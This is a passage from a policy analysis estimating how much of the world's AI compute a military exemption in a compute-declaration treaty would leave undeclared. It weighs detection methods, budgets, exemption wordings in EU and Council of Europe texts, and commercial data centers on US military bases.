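Epoch AI's tracker has grown quickly, from 13 American sites at its start (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) to 86 by September 2026, when it covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). On December 3, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

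This doesn't mean a secret site has a 46 percent chance of appearing in the tracker. Most of the missing compute is presumably in ordinary commercial data centers that Epoch AI hasn't yet researched. On the other hand, Epoch AI finds many sites through company announcements and news, and a secret project would produce little of either. With some exceptions, the tracker also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so new chips in an older government building could easily be missing. Epoch AI warns that it may overlook sites below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100s, or 90,000 H100e with recent Nvidia chips.

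A systematic search could find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below that. Ten megawatts would run about 7,000 H100s, including cooling. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, with only four sites below the cutoff, and nobody had tried to hide the sites in it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that an owner could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

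A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. An analyst who found them all would still have to work out which ones serve an intelligence agency.

Grid records can reveal smaller clusters than images can. AI training draws nearly constant power day and night, while a typical business's average use is only about half its peak. Parshall reports that among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1 percent had a load nearly as flat as a training cluster's. Even 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, and Sacramento's utility has flagged customers who used as little as 3.8 kilowatts. A frontier-scale cluster would stand out far more, because apart from data centers and cryptocurrency mines, only around fifty industrial sites in the United States average 150 megawatts or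 more, and all are in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

A utility would therefore almost certainly know about a 150-megawatt site, even if it didn't know what the site was for. But the public can't normally see these records, and a foreign government would need a treaty or its own intelligence sources to get them.

### The largest American holding that could be missing

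A new government site with 100,000 H100e would need at least 110 megawatts, more than ten times the cutoff in Clymer's test, and would cost about $4 billion. It would also need a substation, a large cooling plant and a construction workforce. Somebody would probably notice it, as reporters noticed both NSA projects before they opened. Analysts are more likely to underestimate the number of AI chips in a building they already know about than to miss a new site this large.

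Based on the Utah center with recent chips, 60,000 H100e is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most that a single government-owned site could have held unnoticed. The extreme case, based on Fort Meade's substation, is about 140,000. That case is hard to reconcile with the agencies' request for more chips and data centers, but the public evidence doesn't exclude it.

An agency could spread a few hundred thousand H100e across dozens of ordinary server rooms without any one building looking unusual. The Pentagon's description of its own GPU clusters as fragmented fits this pattern. Budgets are a better guide than satellites to compute spread out this way, so the more useful ceiling is the high estimate of what agencies could have bought, about 550,000 H100e including the weapons laboratories.

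The tests are weakest for dedicated compute. A tenth of Colossus 2 would be almost 150,000 H100e, enough for a frontier-scale cluster. Reserving it for an intelligence agency would not change the site's owner or power supply. Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements for individual data centers are often secret. Outsiders would need contracts, leaks or access to the site to find such a reservation.

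### Why China is harder to check

We can learn almost nothing about the PLA from the chip-supply test. Epoch AI puts official Chinese purchases in a single category, so there are no named owners whose chips we can subtract. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, since the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips is about twenty times the high estimate for all the chips PLA units own.

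Power use is a more helpful clue if the chips are Chinese. At Horinger's efficiency, a cluster would need about two and a half times as much power as one with the same compute from recent Nvidia chips. It would therefore need more cooling equipment and a bigger substation, which satellites could photograph. A cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips would be harder to find this way.

There is less construction evidence in China than in the United States, because permit records are harder to get and substations are often inside buildings. Satellite images can still reveal a great deal without Beijing's cooperation. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from images of its cooling equipment. But Horinger and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei together have only about 211,000 H100e, or 7 percent of the roughly 3 million in China. Even if every large site were mapped, outsiders would struggle to tell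 which ones the PLA uses, because China closely ties its military to civilian companies.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI compute China could hide under an agreement with the United States. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate that a competent effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate depends on many assumptions about a treaty that doesn't exist. With today's total of 40 million H100e, that range would be 40,000 to 560,000 H100e.

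Most of that range is above the frontier-scale threshold, though the chips may not all be at one site. American intelligence agencies have sources that public researchers lack, so they may know about clusters that are missing from Epoch AI's tracker. There is no public evidence of a secret PLA cluster of 100,000 H100e, but the case against one is weaker than the case against a secret US cluster.

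## The share a military exemption would leave undeclared

A military exemption would probably leave about 0.6 percent of the world's AI compute undeclared if it covered only the chips that defense and intelligence agencies own or that companies reserve for them. The plausible range is 0.2 to 2 percent. An exemption for any data center that does some defense work could leave ten or even a hundred times as much undeclared.

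### The combined estimate

Each cell in this table gives the low, central and high estimates for September 2026, in H100e.

| | Owned | Dedicated | Defense part of shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76,000 / 140,000 / 550,000 | 5,000 / 30,000 / 150,000 | 1,000 / 10,000 / 50,000 |
| China | 3,000 / 13,000 / 66,000 | 3,000 / 17,000 / 84,000 | No estimate |
| France and six other states | 10,000 / 27,000 / 120,000 | Included under owned | No estimate |

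In the low and central cases, the American figures for owned compute include the weapons laboratories and allow for the money agencies spent on renting. The high figure of 550,000 H100e assumes that agencies rented nothing. If they had rented 150,000 H100e for four years, they would have had much less money to buy chips, and their total would be only about 400,000. So the high case for owned and dedicated compute together stays at 550,000.

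China's dedicated figure is the difference between the estimates of its military compute under the narrow and broad definitions. It includes compute owned by defense-linked universities and state-owned defense groups, so it covers more kinds of owner than the American figure.

The shared column is new and very rough. If agencies spend $720 million a year, half of their spending under the JWCC cloud contract, on unclassified work, and a fifth of that pays for accelerators, they rent about 7,000 H100e. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, would need about 11,500 H100e if its peak load were five times the assumed average. The high figure also allows for other contracts.

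Dividing by the 40 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the same date gives the undeclared share.

| Exempt compute | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 89,000 (0.2%) | 180,000 (0.45%) | 740,000 (1.8%) |
| Owned and dedicated | 97,000 (0.2%) | 227,000 (0.6%) | 820,000 (2.1%) |
| With the defense part of shared compute in the US | 98,000 (0.2%) | 237,000 (0.6%) | 870,000 (2.2%) |

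Published hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the central estimate of 227,000 H100e, and almost all of that hardware is at nuclear weapons laboratories. Excluding the American and French nuclear weapons computers would lower the central estimate of the share from 0.6 to 0.4 percent.

The low and high columns assume that every estimate errs in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. But the errors may be correlated, because the estimates for several countries rest on the same guess that militaries spend little of their budgets on AI chips. If that guess is wrong for one country, it may well be wrong for others.

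### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. It covers owned and dedicated compute.

| Input | Range | Undeclared share |
|---|---|---|
| Part of US intelligence and Pentagon technology budgets spent on AI computing | 0.25% to 3% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| US dedicated compute | 5,000 to 150,000 H100e | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| China, broad definition | 6,000 to 150,000 H100e | 0.5% to 0.9% |
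| France and six other states | 10,000 to 120,000 H100e | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| World total | 50 million to 30 million H100e | 0.5% to 0.8% |

American spending affects the estimate most, but the figure for it is an assumption with almost no public evidence behind it. A credible figure for what the CIA and the NSA spend on accelerators would improve the estimate more than a complete list of PLA tenders.

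None of these inputs raises the share above about 1 percent by much. The wording of the exemption can.

### What existing texts exempt

An exemption can apply to an owner, a facility or a use. No AI treaty in force requires states to declare their clusters, so the nearest examples are the military clauses in two European texts and the declaration rules in draft treaties.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems and models, not data centers. Its Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on a system's use, not its owner, and applies whether a public or a private entity carries out the activity, as *Recital 24* confirms. It would therefore cover a system that a cloud company ran only for a defense ministry. If the company also offered that system to banks, the Act would apply,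 at least to the banks' use.

Negotiators settled this wording in the last stage of their talks. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it will be hard to apply because the Act excludes national security but not public security, and the two are difficult to separate. A police database for counterterrorism could arguably fall under either. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change the military exclusion.

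The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024), a human rights treaty, goes further and excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope under Article 3(4). The European Commission (2025) attributes this exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defense out of the organization's work. Article 3(2) also lets states exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

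Both clauses define their exemptions by subject, which is close to defining them by use, but neither contains the word "exclusively", and something can relate to national defense and to many other things. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the convention's explanatory report, it applies to any type of entity.

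In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a draft treaty that takes the opposite approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Article V of the treaty would require each state to place every cluster above 16 H100e in a declared facility, whoever owns it. States would have 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and number of chips, and would have to update it at least every 90 days.

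The draft agreement contains no military exemption, but Article VII allows inspectors to treat sites differently according to "their sensitivity as relevant to national security". A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but they insist somebody must still verify what the chips are doing. They also concede different treatment could weaken the agreement if states saw it as unfair.

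A limit of 16 H100e would cover almost every military machine counted so far. The single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs at the Naval Postgraduate School would be far over the limit, as would the Pentagon's Nautilus and Raider, with about 40 H100e each. Because the draft would move clusters below 1,000 H100e into larger monitored facilities, the Pentagon might have to stop housing Nautilus and Raider at its own centers. The 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would not be covered, since the rule applies only above 16.

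An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draws principles from both the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set very different precedents for a military exemption. The nuclear treaty doesn't require the five recognized nuclear powers to open their military sites to inspectors. The chemical convention requires every member to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, which were mostly military.

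### The share under each wording

A declaration rule with these clauses would leave the following amounts of compute undeclared. The fourth row assumes that a tenth of the relevant companies' compute is at sites that do some defense work.

| Wording | What it depends on | Central undeclared share |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Cluster size | 0% if states comply |
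| Clusters that a defense or intelligence body owns | Owner | 0.45% |
| Clusters used exclusively for defense, as in the EU's Act | Use | About 0.6% |
| Any facility with some defense work | Facility | About 6% |
| All facilities of companies that do defense work | Owner and use | About 60% |

None of the actual texts bases its exemption on who owns the hardware, though that may be the most natural reading of "military compute". The exemptions in both European texts would extend to company hardware. A negotiator who expected to exempt only the ministry's own machines could find that the clause also covers Amazon's secret cloud regions.

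The word "exclusively" would keep the undeclared share small, but it is hard to apply to a cluster. France planned to lend time on its military supercomputer Asgard to civilian ministries, and Livermore's Tuolumne is used mostly for open science. Under a strict reading, either could lose its exemption. If the word applied to each job rather than to the whole cluster, the same chips would move in and out of the exemption several times a day, and no register could track them.

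Foreign states would also struggle to check a claim that a cluster runs only military work. They can often find out who owns a building, but they would need access to the machines, or very good monitoring, to confirm how the cluster is used.

The Council of Europe's wording could fit the third row or the fourth, depending on how states interpreted "relating to". The 6 percent is based on the compute of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies on the JWCC contract. Meta, the only hyperscaler not on the contract, had about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 11.5 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Subtracting Meta's share from the hyperscalers' 71 percent leaves roughly 60 percent for the other four, or 24 million H100e today. If a tenth of that is at sites with some defense work, 2.4 million H100e would go undeclared. The tenth is a guess, but even if the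 share were a fiftieth, the exempt amount would be far above the central estimate.

The last row is an extreme case that no government has proposed. But Scher and colleagues mention that some agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the dangers they pose. Combined with an ordinary military exemption, that classification would exempt almost everything the agreement was supposed to count.

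### Shares within each country

The worldwide undeclared share mostly reflects the United States, which has about 72 percent of the world's compute. A rival would care more about how much of a single country's compute goes undeclared.

| Owned and dedicated compute | National total (H100e) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 million | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| China | 3 million | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

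The Chinese percentages are partly circular because the broad estimate for China began as an assumed share of the national total. The narrow estimate, which comes from tenders, gives a central share of 0.4 percent and a high share of 2.2 percent. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that China's military has a larger share of its country's compute than the US military does.

A cluster of a given size still matters more in China. An exempt cluster of 44,000 H100e would be 0.15 percent of American compute but about 1.5 percent of Chinese compute. It would have 3 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, but a third of the capacity of Alibaba's Zhangbei site, one of the largest that Epoch AI has mapped in China. Missing a cluster of this size would therefore make an American assessment of China's position less accurate than it would a Chinese assessment of America's.

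We can't calculate the military share of AI compute for the other seven states because they have no national totals. This is speculation, but Russia could well have the highest military share of all, since export controls have kept its civilian industry short of chips.

### What 44,000 H100e could train

The world share of that cluster is only 0.11 percent. It is also a realistic size for one machine, since El Capitan had about 44,000 H100e at its debut. Suppose it trains a model for 90 days, and each chip achieves 40 percent of the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second:

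$$44{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400 \text{ s}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

Forty percent of peak is at the bottom of the usual range for frontier training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of peak, which would make the cluster two and a half times as fast and bring its total to 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days.

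The table uses the slower rate and shows how long the cluster would need to reach various totals.

| Training operations | What the number marks | Time on 44,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 10 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Training ban begins in the same draft | 16 hours |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 7 days |
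| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 66 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, the largest run known in July 2026 | 11 months |

The cluster looks weak by the standard of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, because it would need eleven months to match that model's training compute. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are usually worse than starting later with better hardware and methods. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept to that trend after Grok 4, they would now use roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and this cluster would need about nine years to match one.

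But some of the best recent models used much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10²⁶ operations each, including the later stages of training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A reply to the post pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Even so, a cluster with 0.11 percent of the world's compute could have supplied the operations for most of this year's Claude models in a little over two months each.

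A developer runs many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A military laboratory that had to discover Anthropic's methods for itself would need several times as much compute as the final run, as well as the data and the people. A laboratory that obtained the methods from a company, by contract or theft, could skip much of that work.

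This cluster is still far smaller than the largest commercial sites. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do around 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in December 2025 in the time the original took. The example cluster could do six or seven in the same time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations per run.

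### Whether a small share matters

There is a good case that an exemption would do little harm to a declaration system at the moment. If it were limited to exclusive military use, states would still declare more than 99 percent of the world's compute. As far as the tracker shows, that would include all 25 of the frontier-scale sites Epoch AI had mapped by June. In the central estimate, the exempt compute is spread over dozens of sites in nine countries and totals less than a sixth of Colossus 2. If governments refuse to sign without an exemption, it seems reasonable to leave half a percent undeclared in order to learn about the rest.

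Scher and colleagues reject this way of counting because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". They were arguing for tracking down old chips instead of monitoring only new ones, but the point applies equally to exempt chips.

The exemption would hide the sites where other states would look first, because a government that wanted to train a model in secret would presumably do it at a military or intelligence site. Other states can already estimate the capacity of a commercial campus from satellite images and company statements, so they would learn the most from declarations about sites for which they have no such evidence.

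An exemption also makes intelligence less useful for proving violations. If every cluster must be declared, finding an undeclared one is enough to prove a violation. With an exemption, the owner can say the cluster is a military site, and the accuser then has to prove what it is for. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and an exemption would give both a lawful way to hide them.

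Which argument is stronger depends on what the rule is for. If states mainly want to know who could match the leading companies, the exemption does little harm today, because no known military site comes close to matching them. If they want to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ operations, the exemption would seriously undermine it. The Navy's Blueback, which has 127 H100e, or about 0.0003 percent of the world's compute, could reach that cap in about three months at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

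For a cap near 10²⁶, which falls between these two cases, the size of the largest exempt site matters much more than the total exempt compute. A single government site of 60,000 H100e, roughly the most that could plausibly have gone unnoticed in the United States, could exceed the cap in 49 days, but the same compute spread across small server rooms on separate classified networks could not easily do so. A treaty could therefore exempt small military clusters but still require states to declare any above, say, 10,000 H100e. By the central estimates, that would require declaring El Capitan and perhaps a few intelligence sites, while most defense ministries' machines would remain exempt.

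A more basic objection is that a state may not need to train its own model. It can run one that somebody else trained if the developer sells access or publishes the weights (the model's learned parameters), or if a spy copies them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on a cluster just small enough to fall outside even the strict rule that Scher and colleagues propose.

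More chips mainly allow more copies of a model to run and more people to use it. At 250 tokens per second per chip, 44,000 H100e could produce about 950 billion tokens a day, roughly a thousand times what the Pentagon reported for agents in its Maven system. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon run worldwide on cheap models. A proportional share of 0.11 percent would be about 2 million agents, enough to run a very large cyber operation or analyze a great many intercepted messages.

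This objection weakens the case for declarations even without a military exemption. A register of clusters doesn't record who has copied a model's weights, and a declared commercial data center can run military agents as well as an exempt one can. Scher and colleagues accept part of the argument. They think that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. That would require knowing what the chips at military sites are doing every day, whereas a declaration would reveal only their number and location.

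## What could make the undeclared share larger

The undeclared share rises only if military compute grows faster than commercial compute, and the world total is multiplying by about 2.6 a year. To reach a given share in three years, military compute has to multiply each year by:

$$2.6 \times \left(\frac{\text{target share}}{\text{present share}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The central estimate for owned and dedicated compute is 227,000 H100e, or 0.57 percent of the 40 million that chip designers had sold by September 2026. To reach ten percent in three years, that share would have to grow 17.6-fold, or about 2.6-fold a year. If total compute also grew 2.6-fold a year, military compute would have to grow about 6.8-fold a year.

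| Share in September 2029 | Military compute needed (H100e) | Annual growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57% (no change) | 4 million | 2.6-fold |
| 1% | 7 million | 3.1-fold |
| 2% | 14 million | 4.0-fold |
| 5% | 35 million | 5.4-fold |
| 10% | 70 million | 6.8-fold |

Even if the all-in cost fell from $40,000 to $10,000 per H100e, 70 million H100e would cost $700 billion, almost half of the Pentagon's total budget request for fiscal 2027.

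In the table, the world total is assumed to keep growing at today's rate and pass 700 million H100e in 2029. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that many chips would need about 600 gigawatts, more than the combined average output of all American power plants. Chips will get more efficient, but commercial growth could still easily slow. If it fell to 1.5-fold a year while military compute kept growing 2.6-fold, the share would reach 3 percent in three years.

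### Buying more chips

If Congress funded the Pentagon's 2027 request in full, the procurement money would buy about 840,000 H100e in the central case. The separate $9 billion request for the CIA and the NSA would buy about 225,000 more. Few of these chips would be running before 2028. At the current growth rate, the world would have about 270 million H100e by September 2028. The new chips and today's military stock would together make up 0.48 percent of that total, slightly less than the present share. In the high case for both requests, they would make up 0.9 percent.

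These figures leave out purchases from ordinary budgets and by other countries, so the real share would be somewhat higher. Still, the largest AI purchase the Pentagon has ever proposed would do little more than keep its share of compute from shrinking as the market grows.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in June that it would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast" without the reconciliation money, according to MeriTalk. The department might then have to cut back on traditional weapons, perhaps to protect newer programs such as AI.

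### Commercial data centers on military land

Relabeling could raise the share much faster than buying new chips, because it would draw on the existing commercial stock. The US armed forces are already inviting companies to build commercial data centers on their bases, which makes it harder to distinguish military compute from commercial compute.

In March 2026, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would finance, build and operate data centers there, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Carlyle has since leased the Fort Bliss land, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*.

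The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by late 2027 and a complex that draws 3 gigawatts by 2029. Veronica Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, described plans "approaching 2.5 gigawatts" in a letter to the Army secretary. If the complex draws 2.5 to 3 gigawatts in total, 1.3 times the power used for computing, and has 860 to 1,180 H100e per megawatt of computing power, as at Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2, it would have 1.7 to 2.7 million H100e when finished. That is at least 30 times the combined compute of all the military machines the US government has disclosed.

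There is good reason to doubt that the complex will get that big. At $40,000 per H100e, it would cost roughly $70 billion to $110 billion at full size, but Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the expected cost of each project at $2 billion. That would buy only 50,000 H100e, too few to fill the first 100 megawatts. However, the $2 billion may cover just the first buildings, with tenants paying for their own chips.

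Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business. The Army would get a more secure portion in exchange for the lease, according to The Washington Times (2026). The size of that portion is not public. If it were a tenth of the finished complex, it would be 170,000 to 270,000 H100e, about as much as the central estimate for all military compute today. The Army's portion would count as dedicated compute, and the rest would be ordinary commercial compute on a base.

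The Air Force has less claim to the data centers it wants on its land. In October 2025, it offered sites at five bases for projects of at least 100 megawatts. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that private owners would run these centers, which "will primarily support commercial use". The Air Force doesn't require or guarantee any use of its own, and any Air Force customer would need a separate agreement. Where possible, it would move the base's fence to put the data center outside the security perimeter.

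| Site | Planned size | Owner | Main user | H100e with recent chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, first phase (2027) | About 100 MW of computing | Carlyle | Carlyle's customers, with a portion for the Army | 86,000 to 118,000 |
| Fort Bliss, complete (2029) | 2.5 to 3 GW in total | Carlyle | Same | 1.7 to 2.7 million |
| Dugway (2029) | Acreage only | CyrusOne | Commercial customers, with a portion for the Army | Unknown |
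| Five Air Force bases | At least 100 MW each | Private companies | Commercial customers | At least 430,000 in total |

The Army may host data centers at nine more bases. In November 2026, it offered 25-year leases at these bases, with bids due by January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army will reject any data center proposal that doesn't include a power plant.

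If all of Fort Bliss counted as military, its effect on the military share of world compute would depend on when it opened. The finished complex would equal 4 to 7 percent of today's world total but only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the 700 million H100e projected for 2029. The 2029 percentage is too low, because the world total can only grow that much if chips improve, and Fort Bliss would get the better chips too. If those chips delivered three times as much computing per megawatt, the site would make up about 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the 2029 total.

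### What Congress objects to

Most objections in Congress concern the bases and their neighbors. In a letter, Escobar criticized the rushed environmental review and the location beside residential areas. She also noted that the Army had not finished its anti-terrorism assessments, although it considers such computing strategically important.

Other lawmakers object to foreign parts. In July 2026, the House passed a defense policy bill that would bar companies on military land from using certain foreign-made circuit boards and chips, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The Army warned that the ban would put more than $1.3 billion of private investment at risk. In June, a senior Army official had argued that American manufacturers don't yet make some of the necessary components, as Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation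 Risks Data Center Push* (2026) reported.

*Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026) would have required the defense secretary to tell Congress, before signing a lease, which military programs would use a data center and whether companies would use it too. It would also have required annual reports on the center's military uses. The House Armed Services Committee rejected data center amendments at about the same time, possibly including this one (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*).

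### The Mississippi lawsuit

A government can also claim that a data center on private land serves national security. The Justice Department did so in 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit against a Mississippi power plant that supplies xAI's data centers. In a supporting statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described xAI's model Grok as critical to national security and disclosed that US forces had used it to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran, as Terrill reported.

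Stanley's own figures suggest that this direct military use needs few chips. He said the Maven system used nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. At 250 tokens per second per chip, that is an average load of about 90 H100e. Those chips are presumably in a classified facility, not at xAI's commercial sites.

His argument for the power plant was about training instead. He said that closing the plant would reduce xAI's capacity to develop future versions of Grok, including the government version, and hurt the Pentagon's ability to carry out its mission. The same reasoning could apply to almost any chip that helps train a model the military uses.

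Exempting Colossus 2 alone would raise the undeclared share from about 0.6 percent to almost 4 percent. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had 1.475 million H100e there by late November 2026. That was about 27 times the compute of all disclosed American military machines, and about 3 percent of the roughly 47 million H100e that chip designers had sold by then.

The Justice Department was arguing about a power plant, not a declaration rule, and nothing in Terrill's account suggests that it wanted to classify the data centers as military. But a government that has told a court that a site is vital to national security is likely to keep that argument in mind when it negotiates a treaty.

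### Compulsory powers

The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president order companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. The law also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A priority order for a tenth of the hyperscalers' compute would reserve about 2.8 million H100e, or 7 percent of the world total, without any new data centers.

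The government still has to pay for what it orders under the act, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The original version also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. It is unclear how far courts would let a president go in reserving commercial cloud capacity, especially in peacetime.

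The government can also use the same law to require declarations. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make companies report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, told officials to draw up a plan within 90 days for access to advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities. Congress would still have to fund the facilities. The memorandum also calls for partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology. Its public text gives the government no power to take private compute.

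The memorandum can put the most pressure on companies through their government contracts. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) pointed out that agencies must also end their agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy. The threat of losing contracts might persuade a company to reserve more chips for the military, though it could also choose to give up the contracts. The memorandum also promised a classified annex, which might go further, but no presidential memorandum, classified or not, can give the government powers that the law doesn't.

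### A state-run frontier project

A government that developed frontier AI itself would change the share more than any of its current plans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the arrangement might be more like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than a traditional government laboratory. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. It also recommended giving AI supplies the highest priority rating for defense orders. Together, the two measures would combine a state project with the compulsory powers described above.

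In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), a state-led Chinese group uses almost half of the country's AI compute in 2026 and sends most new chips to one secure zone. Half of China's roughly 3 million H100e would be about 1.5 million, or almost 4 percent of the world total. There is no public sign of such a zone, and the largest mapped Chinese sites belong to Alibaba and Huawei.

An American project that took control of a tenth of the country's compute would have about 2.9 million H100e, or 7 percent of the world total. It would count toward the undeclared share only if the exemption covered it. A project under the Energy Department's science laboratories might have to be declared, while the same machines under the Pentagon would not.

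The case against such a project is fairly strong in the United States. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that security agencies run on computing and models that private companies built and the government "cannot replicate". The June memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and allows them to develop their own where commercial products don't meet their needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would notice a Manhattan-style project and might sabotage it.

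China's leaders have more power to pool chips, but they have far fewer of them, and taking half would badly hurt the companies that make the country's best models. A crisis could make leaders in either country more willing to pool chips. Without one, closer contracts with existing companies seem much more likely than a state-run project.

### Whether an exemption would encourage relabeling

Armed forces already put data centers on bases because they have spare land and companies want sites and power. No declaration rule exists yet, but one that exempted military data centers would add another reason. The military label could let a government hide capacity from its rivals, and it might let a company avoid foreign inspections or keep its plans from competitors.

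Most companies would probably not want to turn a whole commercial campus into a military one. A site that serves foreign customers and employs foreign engineers would be awkward to run as a secure facility. Companies also often attract investors by advertising how much computing capacity they have, which secrecy would make harder. A government could still persuade a few companies, and a few very large campuses would be enough to raise the undeclared share noticeably.

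The wording would decide how much relabeling is possible. The table applies four tests to the American sites.

| What makes compute exempt | Fort Bliss | Air Force sites | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defense body owns the chips | No | No | No |
| Only defense bodies use the chips | The Army's portion | No | No |
| The site does some defense work | Whole site | If an agency rents capacity | Arguably |
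| The site is on military land | Whole site | Yes | No |

A test based on ownership would have to refer to the chips. Land ownership is a poor guide because the government can keep the land, along with regulatory authority and inspection rights, while a company runs the data center, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). Building ownership is also unreliable. The Texas Tribune reported that the Army might eventually own the data center buildings at Fort Bliss. Even if the test referred to the chips, a government could buy a company's chips and let the company keep using them.

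A test of exclusive use would close that loophole. If governments shared reports like the ones Garamendi proposed, other states could check exclusive use more easily, but they would still depend on each government's own account of how it used the chips.

A size limit is easier to check than exclusive use, because a site's power supply and construction give a rough idea of how many chips it could hold. Under a limit of 10,000 H100e, even the first phase of Fort Bliss would be far too large for the exemption.

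The most robust exemption would combine these tests, covering only clusters that are below the size limit, owned by a defense body, and used only by defense bodies. It should also bar states from withdrawing a site they have already declared. Otherwise, a government could declare a commercial campus one year and reclassify it as exempt the next.

### Signs that the share is rising

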